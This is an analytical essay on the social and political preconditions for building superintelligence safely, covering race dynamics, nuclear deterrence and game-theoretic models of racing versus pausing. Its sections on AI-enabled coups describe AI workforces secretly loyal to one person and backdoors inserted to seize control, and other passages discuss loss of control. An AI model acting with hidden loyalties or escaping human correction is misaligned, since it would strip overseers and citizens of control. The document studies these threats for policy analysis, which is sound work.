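# Are human societies ready for superintelligence? The social and political preconditions for building it safely

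## What it means to say that society must be ready first

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading AI companies are working towards it. Much of the research on making it safe is technical, but some writers argue that technical work will not be enough. They hold that societies must change before anyone builds superintelligence: the public must consent, institutions must be able to govern it, rival powers must agree on restraint, or people and states must compete less for dominance.

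Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them. Readiness is the degree to which a society can decide on, oversee and absorb superintelligence without catastrophe or domination by a few. A precondition is something that, on a given view, must hold before anyone builds superintelligence, not merely something that would help.

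Writers on superintelligence have different machines in mind. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might set off an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which each generation of AI does the research that produces a better one. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets a lower bar. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Most of the political questions already arise at that lower level, so a society that waited to prepare until superintelligence in the strict sense was in sight would start late.

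### Why alignment would not settle the matter

If researchers solved alignment tomorrow, AI systems would do what whoever controlled them wanted, and the outcome would depend on who that was. Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. His first worry is what the country wants, which alignment would resolve. But a country that follows instructions is in effect a country of mercenaries. Terrorists could use some of its people to do far more damage than they could alone, and a dictator or rogue company that controlled all of it might dominate the world.

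Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways in which such domination could come about. The first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chooses. Or a regime could use automated security and surveillance to dominate its own citizens, even without a lead over foreign rivals. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Automation would weaken that dependence, and a regime that can survive without the support of the public or of wider elites can keep more of the national income and control its citizens more closely.

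Developers may also fail to use safety techniques that already exist. In a race to be first, they may cut safety research, refuse delays for testing, or skip control methods that make a system slower or more expensive to run. For this reason, Bostrom and colleagues' call for AI safety covers both techniques that work without adding too much delay or expense and conditions that encourage developers to use them. The technical work is still necessary, because even a peaceful and well-governed society could lose control of a system that nobody knew how to align.

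### Four preconditions, and how strongly people hold them

The demand that society be ready first contains at least four separate demands.

Public consent means that the people who would bear the risk agree to it beforehand. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the danger. They infer that she is owed a share of the benefits, which is much weaker than a right to refuse. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes further and calls for a ban until there is strong public support, among other conditions. Developers have adopted some of this language. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that highly capable AI "must be democratically governed", and that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

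Capable institutions are governments, regulators and companies that understand the technology, can act in time, and can enforce their decisions. Agreement between rival powers means that states able to build superintelligence, above all the United States and China, accept common limits and can check that the others keep them. The most demanding of the four is a change in behaviour or values, so that people and states seek dominance less. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo and the historian Michael Bess have each proposed a version of this change.

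A society can meet one of these conditions and fail the rest. Two governments could sign a treaty with good inspections without consulting voters. A public could consent on the basis of bad information. A highly competent state might use its abilities to try to win the race to superintelligence, in which case better institutions in one country would make the world less safe.

People also hold these demands with different strength. On the strictest view, nobody may build superintelligence until, for example, a treaty between the United States and China is in force. This amounts to a moratorium, a halt to development until stated conditions are met. A milder view is that the treaty would improve the odds, but building without it might still be the right choice. On a third view, the treaty must exist by the time the systems become dangerous, but the two sides can negotiate it while AI advances,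 perhaps with AI's help. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue for something like this third view about preparation in general.

Evidence for one of these views may not affect the others. A credible route to a good outcome without the treaty would refute the strict view, but not the claim that a treaty would help, which requires only that the treaty do more good than harm. The view that negotiators can do the work during the transition depends mostly on how fast AI and diplomacy move. Anyone who holds the strict view also has to say how much readiness is enough, since readiness is a matter of degree: for example, what share of the public must be ready, or how reliable inspections must be.

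### Where the idea comes from

The worry that human power is outgrowing human maturity is older than modern AI. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) observed that a species had for the first time become able to wipe itself out, just as it had become able to travel to other planets. He asked whether humans can "be trusted with civilization-threatening technologies". People usually call this predicament "technological adolescence", after a line in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. In the film, an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived that stage without destroying itself. Sagan thought societies could grow up. In a commentary for the tenth-anniversary release of his television series *Cosmos*, transcribed as *Our Technological Adolescence*, he noted that the walls between hostile ideologies had fallen since 1980 and that "the impossible has come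 to pass".

Luke Muehlhauser applied the worry to AI in October 2014, when he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*, he wrote, "This is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs." Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system able to do the jobs people do. Muehlhauser had been at a meeting of influential people where everyone agreed that countries should copy each other's best policies, such as opt-out organ donation, and that this would never happen. He compared giving such a society self-improving AGI to putting a two-year-old in the driver's seat of a backhoe.

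The argument behind the anecdote concerns both how hard the problem is and how competent we are. On difficulty, Muehlhauser held that controlling a system cleverer than its makers raises problems nobody has solved before, and that people may get only a few attempts, whereas they usually learn from dozens or hundreds of failures. He also pointed to the pressure of competition, using an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Without a rule, hockey players almost never wear helmets, because going without gives a slight edge, yet nearly all of them would vote to make helmets compulsory. Once everyone stops wearing one, the edge disappears but the danger remains. A rule solves the players' problem without making them any less competitive. If the race to superintelligence has the same structure, an agreement between rivals might achieve what others think requires a change in values.

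Muehlhauser based his judgement about competence on many cases, and said he had not settled the question. He also supplied the best counterexample. An observer in 1950 might reasonably have doubted that humanity could avoid all-out nuclear war for fifty years, but it did, barely. He mentions another success, the phase-out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Organ donation seems a weaker guide than these cases, because leaders lose almost nothing by leaving a poor donation system alone, while a nuclear war would have killed many of them, and people pay more attention to dangers of that kind. This objection does less to weaken his points about scarce attempts and competitive pressure. Muehlhauser thought the incentives to build AGI were too strong for the world to stop, so rather than calling for a halt, he recommended starting work on the problem earlier and spending more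 on it.

Bostrom and colleagues replaced the general doubt about maturity with a list of what policy would need. They wanted conclusions that people of different politics could share, so they asked how priorities should shift. Let X be the weight that someone now gives to a goal such as economic equality. The question is what weight, f(X), the same person should give it in the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. They call the result a "vector field", because it shows a direction of change from many starting points and no single destination. These are the circumstances that bear most on readiness:

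| What would set the transition apart | What policy should therefore aim for |
|---|---|
| Everyone shares the risk, including people who never agreed to it | Some share of the benefit for everyone exposed |
| Developers may race, and new inventions may make mass destruction cheap | The means to stabilise the world if coordination is about to fail catastrophically |
| Wealth and power may concentrate or change hands abruptly | Enough continuity to keep order and limit both |
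| Events may outrun laws and treaties | Fast and decisive government, or the ability to slow AI down |
| The questions are new, deep and technical | Decision-makers with wisdom and technical understanding |
| Familiar norms may stop working | Rules and principles that can adapt |

The last row matters a great deal for public consent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost any unaided person into almost any position. Agreement won by such a system would mean little, and they suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. People who want public consent therefore have a reason to seek it before these systems arrive.

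Their discussion of wealth makes the demand for better values look less daunting. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, it matters most that the people in control care about others at least a little. A general rise in altruism would be welcome but less important.

Some of the aims conflict, however. Stabilising the world might require intensive global surveillance or one actor with a decisive strategic advantage, and either would be close to the domination that readiness is supposed to prevent. The full list also includes speedy progress, partly because people now alive could miss much longer and better lives if superintelligence came late. These aims are directions in which to push, and Bostrom and colleagues never present them as conditions that must hold before anyone builds superintelligence.

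In January 2026 Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, also expressed this doubt. He wrote that people will soon hold almost unimaginable power, and that it is very uncertain whether their societies, governments and technology "possess the maturity to wield it". He calls the transition inevitable, rates the odds as good if people act decisively and carefully, and favours limited rules now, with stronger ones if evidence of concrete and imminent danger appears. He does not conclude that anyone should wait. His company would bear much of the cost of a halt, which is a reason to examine his reasoning closely, though it does not show that he is wrong. So although Muehlhauser and Amodei both doubt our maturity, neither treats it as a strict precondition.

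### How near the question is

When Muehlhauser wrote, leading AI scientists gave AGI even odds of existing by 2050. The evaluation nonprofit METR now tracks progress by "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are improving fast at the skills AI research needs, and that this improvement is getting harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled about every four months, or roughly eightfold a year, according to Newsroom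 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those are largely software tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. However, METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 just above the bar on such work, while models a year earlier fell clearly below it. Models also lag on everyday work. Inside OpenAI, agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even so, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to devise and put in place. If superintelligence follows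 soon after automated research, a precondition that takes a decade to meet can be met in time only if someone slows AI development.

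## How superintelligence could become a strategic prize

Governments and companies will be reluctant to slow AI development if they believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Superintelligence would then be a strategic prize, something that would give its owner so much power over rivals that actors take large risks to get it first. The argument is that once AI systems take over AI research, a developer with a small lead would pull further ahead. It would turn its better AI into military, economic and persuasive power, and use that power to keep rivals from catching up. Rivals who foresee this would race to build it first, or attack before it is too late.

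*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls belief in the first four steps the "dominance doctrine". It is one of three positions into which the paper sorts published statements by researchers and company leaders. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first builder of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and to keep the system under control. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to become just as powerful, just as soon, but think humanity will lose control of it. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many human tasks without upsetting the basic order of states and markets. Many experts hedge between the three. Someone can reject the dominance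 doctrine because they think AI will not confer that much power or because they think nobody will control it.

### AI takes over AI research

The first step holds only if AI does most or all of the work of improving AI and nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or energy, limits progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated that the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running them about tenfold. Together, these let the number of AI workers at a given level of ability grow 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes only a small share. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

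MacAskill and Moorhouse think training runs could grow roughly 10,000-fold before power shortages limit them. Over a decade, they expect effective computing power for training to grow about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold recently. They still think a century of technological progress in under a decade is likely, though with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

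Direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

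Doubling the pace of research is far from doing it without people. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. According to Newsroom America, this works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to appear, such as choosing a new research direction. If models did everything except choose directions well, human judgement would still limit the pace. The first step has begun, but nobody has shown that it will be completed.

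### A small lead grows

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Whether he is right depends on whether the lead is measured in time or in capability. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and each one's speed depends only on how good its own AI is. The follower stays three months behind, but as both speed up, those three months contain more progress. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a three-month lead would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress.

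For the lead in time to grow too, the leader needs something the follower lacks, such as more chips or methods the follower cannot copy. In a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues also quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

The record so far does not support this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released in November 2026.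 By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

These figures probably understate the lead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. But even ten months is a short lead, and the leader's closest competitors are usually other proprietary developers, who may trail by less.

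Developers that trail the leaders keep up partly by copying them through methods such as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes how Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, after which Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on copying. 佘 thinks Kimi K3.1 Pro refutes them, since it advanced despite the stronger defences. The model is only partial evidence, because its developer could have gathered training material before Anthropic strengthened them.

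Espionage is another route to AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it could, and rely on putting the technology to better use.

People who expect a lasting lead can answer that competitors lag only briefly today because companies sell access to their best models soon after building them, which lets competitors compare their own models against them and train on their outputs. A company or state that expected to dominate the world would have good reason to stop selling access and tighten its security. Anyone who stole its model would also need enough chips to run many copies of it, and during an intelligence explosion the stolen model would soon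 be out of date. A lead could become durable in these ways, but nobody has yet kept one.

### From better AI to power over other states

Amadori and colleagues list what proponents of the dominance doctrine expect from the third step, including new weapons of mass destruction, massed drone swarms, cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate, and automated industries with enormous production capacity. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He concludes that the military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

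The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in another chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. In his view, nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Even a weak state can therefore deter an invasion. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure. The United States has thousands more warheads and far more money, but has been unable to stop the Kim regime from developing nuclear weapons.

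According to Fearon, superintelligence could undo nuclear deterrence only by enabling either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons at sea. A perfect missile shield would be harder still. Attackers could overwhelm it with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling small bombs into the country, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk, so a weaker state that cares more can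 still win.

Fearon also doubts that ideas would turn into hardware quickly. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions by people with different goals. Mueller assumes that economies and militaries will need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely after it arrives. That is a serious problem for a leader whose head start is three to ten months. Automated factories would shorten the delay, but someone has to build the first ones, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect people and institutions to speed up much less than research.

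Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better able to judge what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent than gorillas are to foresee how humans might defeat them. They add that being hard to imagine does not make a threat improbable. Fearon answers at least part of this by arguing that if one assumes superintelligence could have any power that physics allows, nobody could trust even their own government with it, so racing to acquire it would make little sense.

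Rendall and colleagues are right that nobody can rule out a way around deterrence. But a president who orders a disarming strike needs to be nearly certain that it will work, and a state that fears such a strike can start protecting its weapons now. Fearon concedes that these efforts could set off a costly and dangerous arms race. On present evidence, his case is stronger than theirs for states whose nuclear forces are well protected.

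Nuclear deterrence would not protect every country or prevent every kind of loss. Most states have no nuclear weapons, and a country with superintelligence might defeat or coerce them. Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory that a nuclear power does not regard as vital, and says that better targeting might help China early in an attack on Taiwan. A nuclear deterrent also does nothing to stop a country from losing its markets or diplomatic influence. Fearon expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups gaining access to biological and chemical weapons.

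Fearon's argument is weakest on persuasion, because a state that could control the minds of enemy leaders would not need to destroy their missiles. He grants that an AI able to persuade huge majorities of any opinion would have "God-like power", but considers this fanciful and expects more division and distrust instead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others that, according to its title, found that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Beating experts at persuasion is still far from controlling a government whose members talk to one another, know they may be targets, and can use their own AI advisers.

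### Power at home

Nuclear deterrence does not protect people from their own rulers. Bostrom and colleagues had already noted that automation would free rulers from their dependence on soldiers and officials. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, developed the point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Fearon cites. They consider cases in which a head of state, military official or leader of an AI project creates a workforce of AI systems loyal only to that person. Some systems might be secretly loyal to one person, which others would struggle to detect. The workforce might also control armies of robots and drones.

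Plotters with an AI workforce would need fewer human accomplices who might inform on them, perhaps none outside the group that controls the systems. They could succeed only if AI did much of the work of the army, police and administration, they controlled whom it obeyed, and nobody else had comparable AI with which to resist. The time it takes to turn AI capabilities into hardware is less of an obstacle to seizing power at home than to gaining it abroad, because a government may already have bought drones and automated its offices for ordinary reasons, in which case the plotters would only need to take these over.

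Amadori and colleagues, in the 2026 conference version of their paper, warn that a state could win the race to superintelligence and then fall to a "snap coup", in which a single engineer or foreign hacker might take control of the system by inserting a backdoor. This weakens the argument that democracies should race to keep superintelligence out of the hands of dictators, since Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The plotters would also be at risk, because after cutting other people out they would have few left to check whether the AI was obeying them.

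MacAskill and Moorhouse propose reducing the danger by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and by keeping advanced AI available to many parties. However, Fearon worries that wide access could make terrorism easier, so a society that protects itself against one danger may become more exposed to the other.

### Keeping rivals from catching up

An advantage that lasts a few months is worth much less than one its holder can make permanent. Amadori and colleagues describe how the leader might use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. Some proponents hope to secure the lead more gently. Aschenbrenner suggests that once an American victory is certain, the United States should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepts limits on the spread of superintelligence.

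Deterrence is again an obstacle in both versions. Shutting down an AI programme in a nuclear-armed country would be much like shutting down North Korea's weapons programme, which the United States has not managed to do despite its enormous superiority. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might make better methods possible, such as sabotage that the victim never notices. But the victim could rebuild, so the leader would have to keep finding and disabling new sites for as long as it wanted to stay ahead.

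Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack before the United States had superintelligence, and would afterwards either give in or be easy to disarm. His proposed deal also depends on Washington making safety a priority, but the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Both plans also require the leader to control its own superintelligence, because without that control there would be no winner to impose terms.

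### Racing, or striking first

The last step depends on what leaders believe. Mueller argues that the actual pace and consequences of AGI matter less for deterrence and stability than what decision-makers expect them to be. A government that wrongly believed in the dominance doctrine would still have a reason to race.

Attacking first could also look rational. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's 1995 theory of war. War is wasteful, so two states should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. But a state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to respect the settlement later. Suppose two equal rivals each hold half of what they are disputing, and one will soon be able to take nine-tenths. The other can expect to keep a tenth if it waits. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, but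 it also suffers losses from the war. Fighting is the better choice if those losses are worth less than four-tenths of what is in dispute. The losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than that, which is the main reason to doubt that either superpower would start one over AI.

Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. But they do not rule out war. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival in the middle of an intelligence explosion. They also warn that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could draw the United States and China into a war that neither had planned. Mueller lists quieter ways to attack an AI programme, including cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination.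 These would cost much less than open war, and the victim might struggle to prove who was responsible.

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that being first to AGI brings such an advantage that the United States and China each have an incentive to launch an unsafe system before the other can. According to the article, they are already in a "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology is dangerous but fear the other's success more. This conclusion follows only if the advantage is that large, or if both governments believe it is.

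American leaders often talk as if superintelligence were a strategic prize. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The evidence that China is racing is weaker. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also acted inconsistently with its leaders' talk by allowing Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one.

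Such a race would carry three risks, in their account. A country could lose the race. The race could provoke a war, because AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make the balance of power harder to judge. And everyone could lose control of the AI. Racing tempts developers to skimp on safety, as Bostrom and colleagues warned. It also leaves less time to solve alignment and encourages secrecy between the countries that would most need to share what they learn. The least careful developer may then finish first, a possibility game theorists have modeled.

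Aschenbrenner uses the third risk to argue for racing: a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety work. The plan is coherent, but it works only if the lead is long enough. A developer three months ahead can do at most three months of extra safety work before it loses first place, and it would have to give up its lead just when it expected that lead to be most valuable.

A country that doubts that it, or anyone, can win the race to superintelligence can instead prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to do this by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If nuclear powers also protected their deterrents, superintelligence would be less of a prize and coming second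 would be less frightening.

The weakest step in the argument is from a lead in AI to power over a nuclear-armed rival. The leader would have to find a way around nuclear deterrence that nobody has yet identified, build the hardware for it, and trust it without a full test. It would have to do all this before a competitor only months behind could catch up or take countermeasures.

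## When rivals race and when they hold back

Rivals may not race for superintelligence even if it is a strategic prize. They may fear losing control of it more than coming second, and each side's best choice may depend on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. A game gives each player a set of options and a numerical payoff for every combination of options the players might choose. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

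Most of the dispute is about whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. A treaty must do more in a prisoner's dilemma, where it has to change the payoffs with punishments or rewards, than in a trust dilemma, where it only has to assure each side that the other is complying.

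A trust dilemma can end in a race even if neither side wants dominance. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe the security dilemma from the study of arms races, in which what one country does to protect itself threatens others, especially when nobody can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. A government that builds superintelligence only to avoid being dominated may look to other countries just like one that hopes to dominate.

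### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later writers start from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The enmity e runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

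Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Suppose there are n teams and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, but that matters to the team only if it wins, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ is larger than en. Adding teams makes each one more reckless, because each is less likely to win and therefore less likely to face the danger from its own AI.

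With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figures from 33% to 19% and from 42% to 23%. Adding teams usually increases the danger. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

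In this model a disaster is never worse than a bitter rival's victory, so the model cannot represent a state that would much prefer defeat to extinction. The teams also choose only once and cannot see and respond to what others do. Later models relax one or both of these assumptions.

### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of catastrophe exceed the value of winning. They conclude that a moratorium could be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and campaigns for a ban, but readers can check their algebra for themselves. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and five quantities determine what they get:

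| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | The capability gap: how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and wealth |
| W | The winner's advantage: how much worse off the loser is than the winner when the winner's system is safe, from 0 to 1 |
| C | The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence |
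| s | The chance that the winner's system is safe: 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, which implies a 15% risk of catastrophe, after looking at surveys of AI researchers. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead. When the states are level, each has a one-half chance. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5, and a lone racer that starts level wins 82% of the time.

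Let p be a state's chance of winning, s its own safety level and r its rival's. Its expected payoff is

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

The first half covers the cases in which the state wins, safely or not. The second covers those in which its rival wins. For two level states, with W = 1 so that the loser gets nothing, the formula gives these payoffs:

| A state's choice | Its rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
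|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

The same two states, with the same technology, are in different games depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be (C). When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, which makes it a trust dilemma. When C is 10, a state should pause whatever its rival does.

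The points at which the game changes follow from setting the payoffs of racing and pausing equal. Let q be the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice, and let s now stand for the racing safety level, 0.85. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ qW(1 − exp(−B))/(1 − s) − 1,

and pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ qsW(exp(B) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Each formula applies once to the leader and once to the follower, giving four thresholds. When the states are level, the leader's and follower's thresholds are the same. Both states then race if C is below about 1.59 and pause if it is above about 8.86. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust.

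Trust determines whether states race or hold back over such a wide range because holding back alone achieves little. If a state pauses while its rival races, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, and the state's own chance of a safe win falls from 42.5% to 18.2%. If the rival also pauses, the state eliminates a 12.3% risk of catastrophe by pausing rather than racing, but its chance of a safe win is 50% instead of 69.5%.

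A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. With W = 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty about the technology also helps, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins. Doubling σ to 0.2 while W stays at 1 lowers the thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16.

A lead can make a safe outcome easier or harder to reach, depending on C. Suppose Δ is 0.2, so that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Both race if C is below about 1.35, and both pause if it is above 3.56. In between, for instance at C = 2.5, the leader pauses because it has little to gain from racing, while the follower races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The follower then wins 38% of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%. Two level states with the same C could avoid that risk entirely if they trusted each other.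 At C = 5 a lead helps, because level states still need trust, whereas the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and so the follower pauses too. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety, but the plan works only if the follower also fears catastrophe enough to pause.

Roussel and colleagues call the four outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust, Subversion (only the follower races) and Safe Harmony (both pause).

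### What counts as a pause

The word "pause" is misleading here. When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. A mutual pause therefore represents an agreement to develop it carefully, with precautions that work perfectly, rather than a permanent ban, under which nobody would collect anything.

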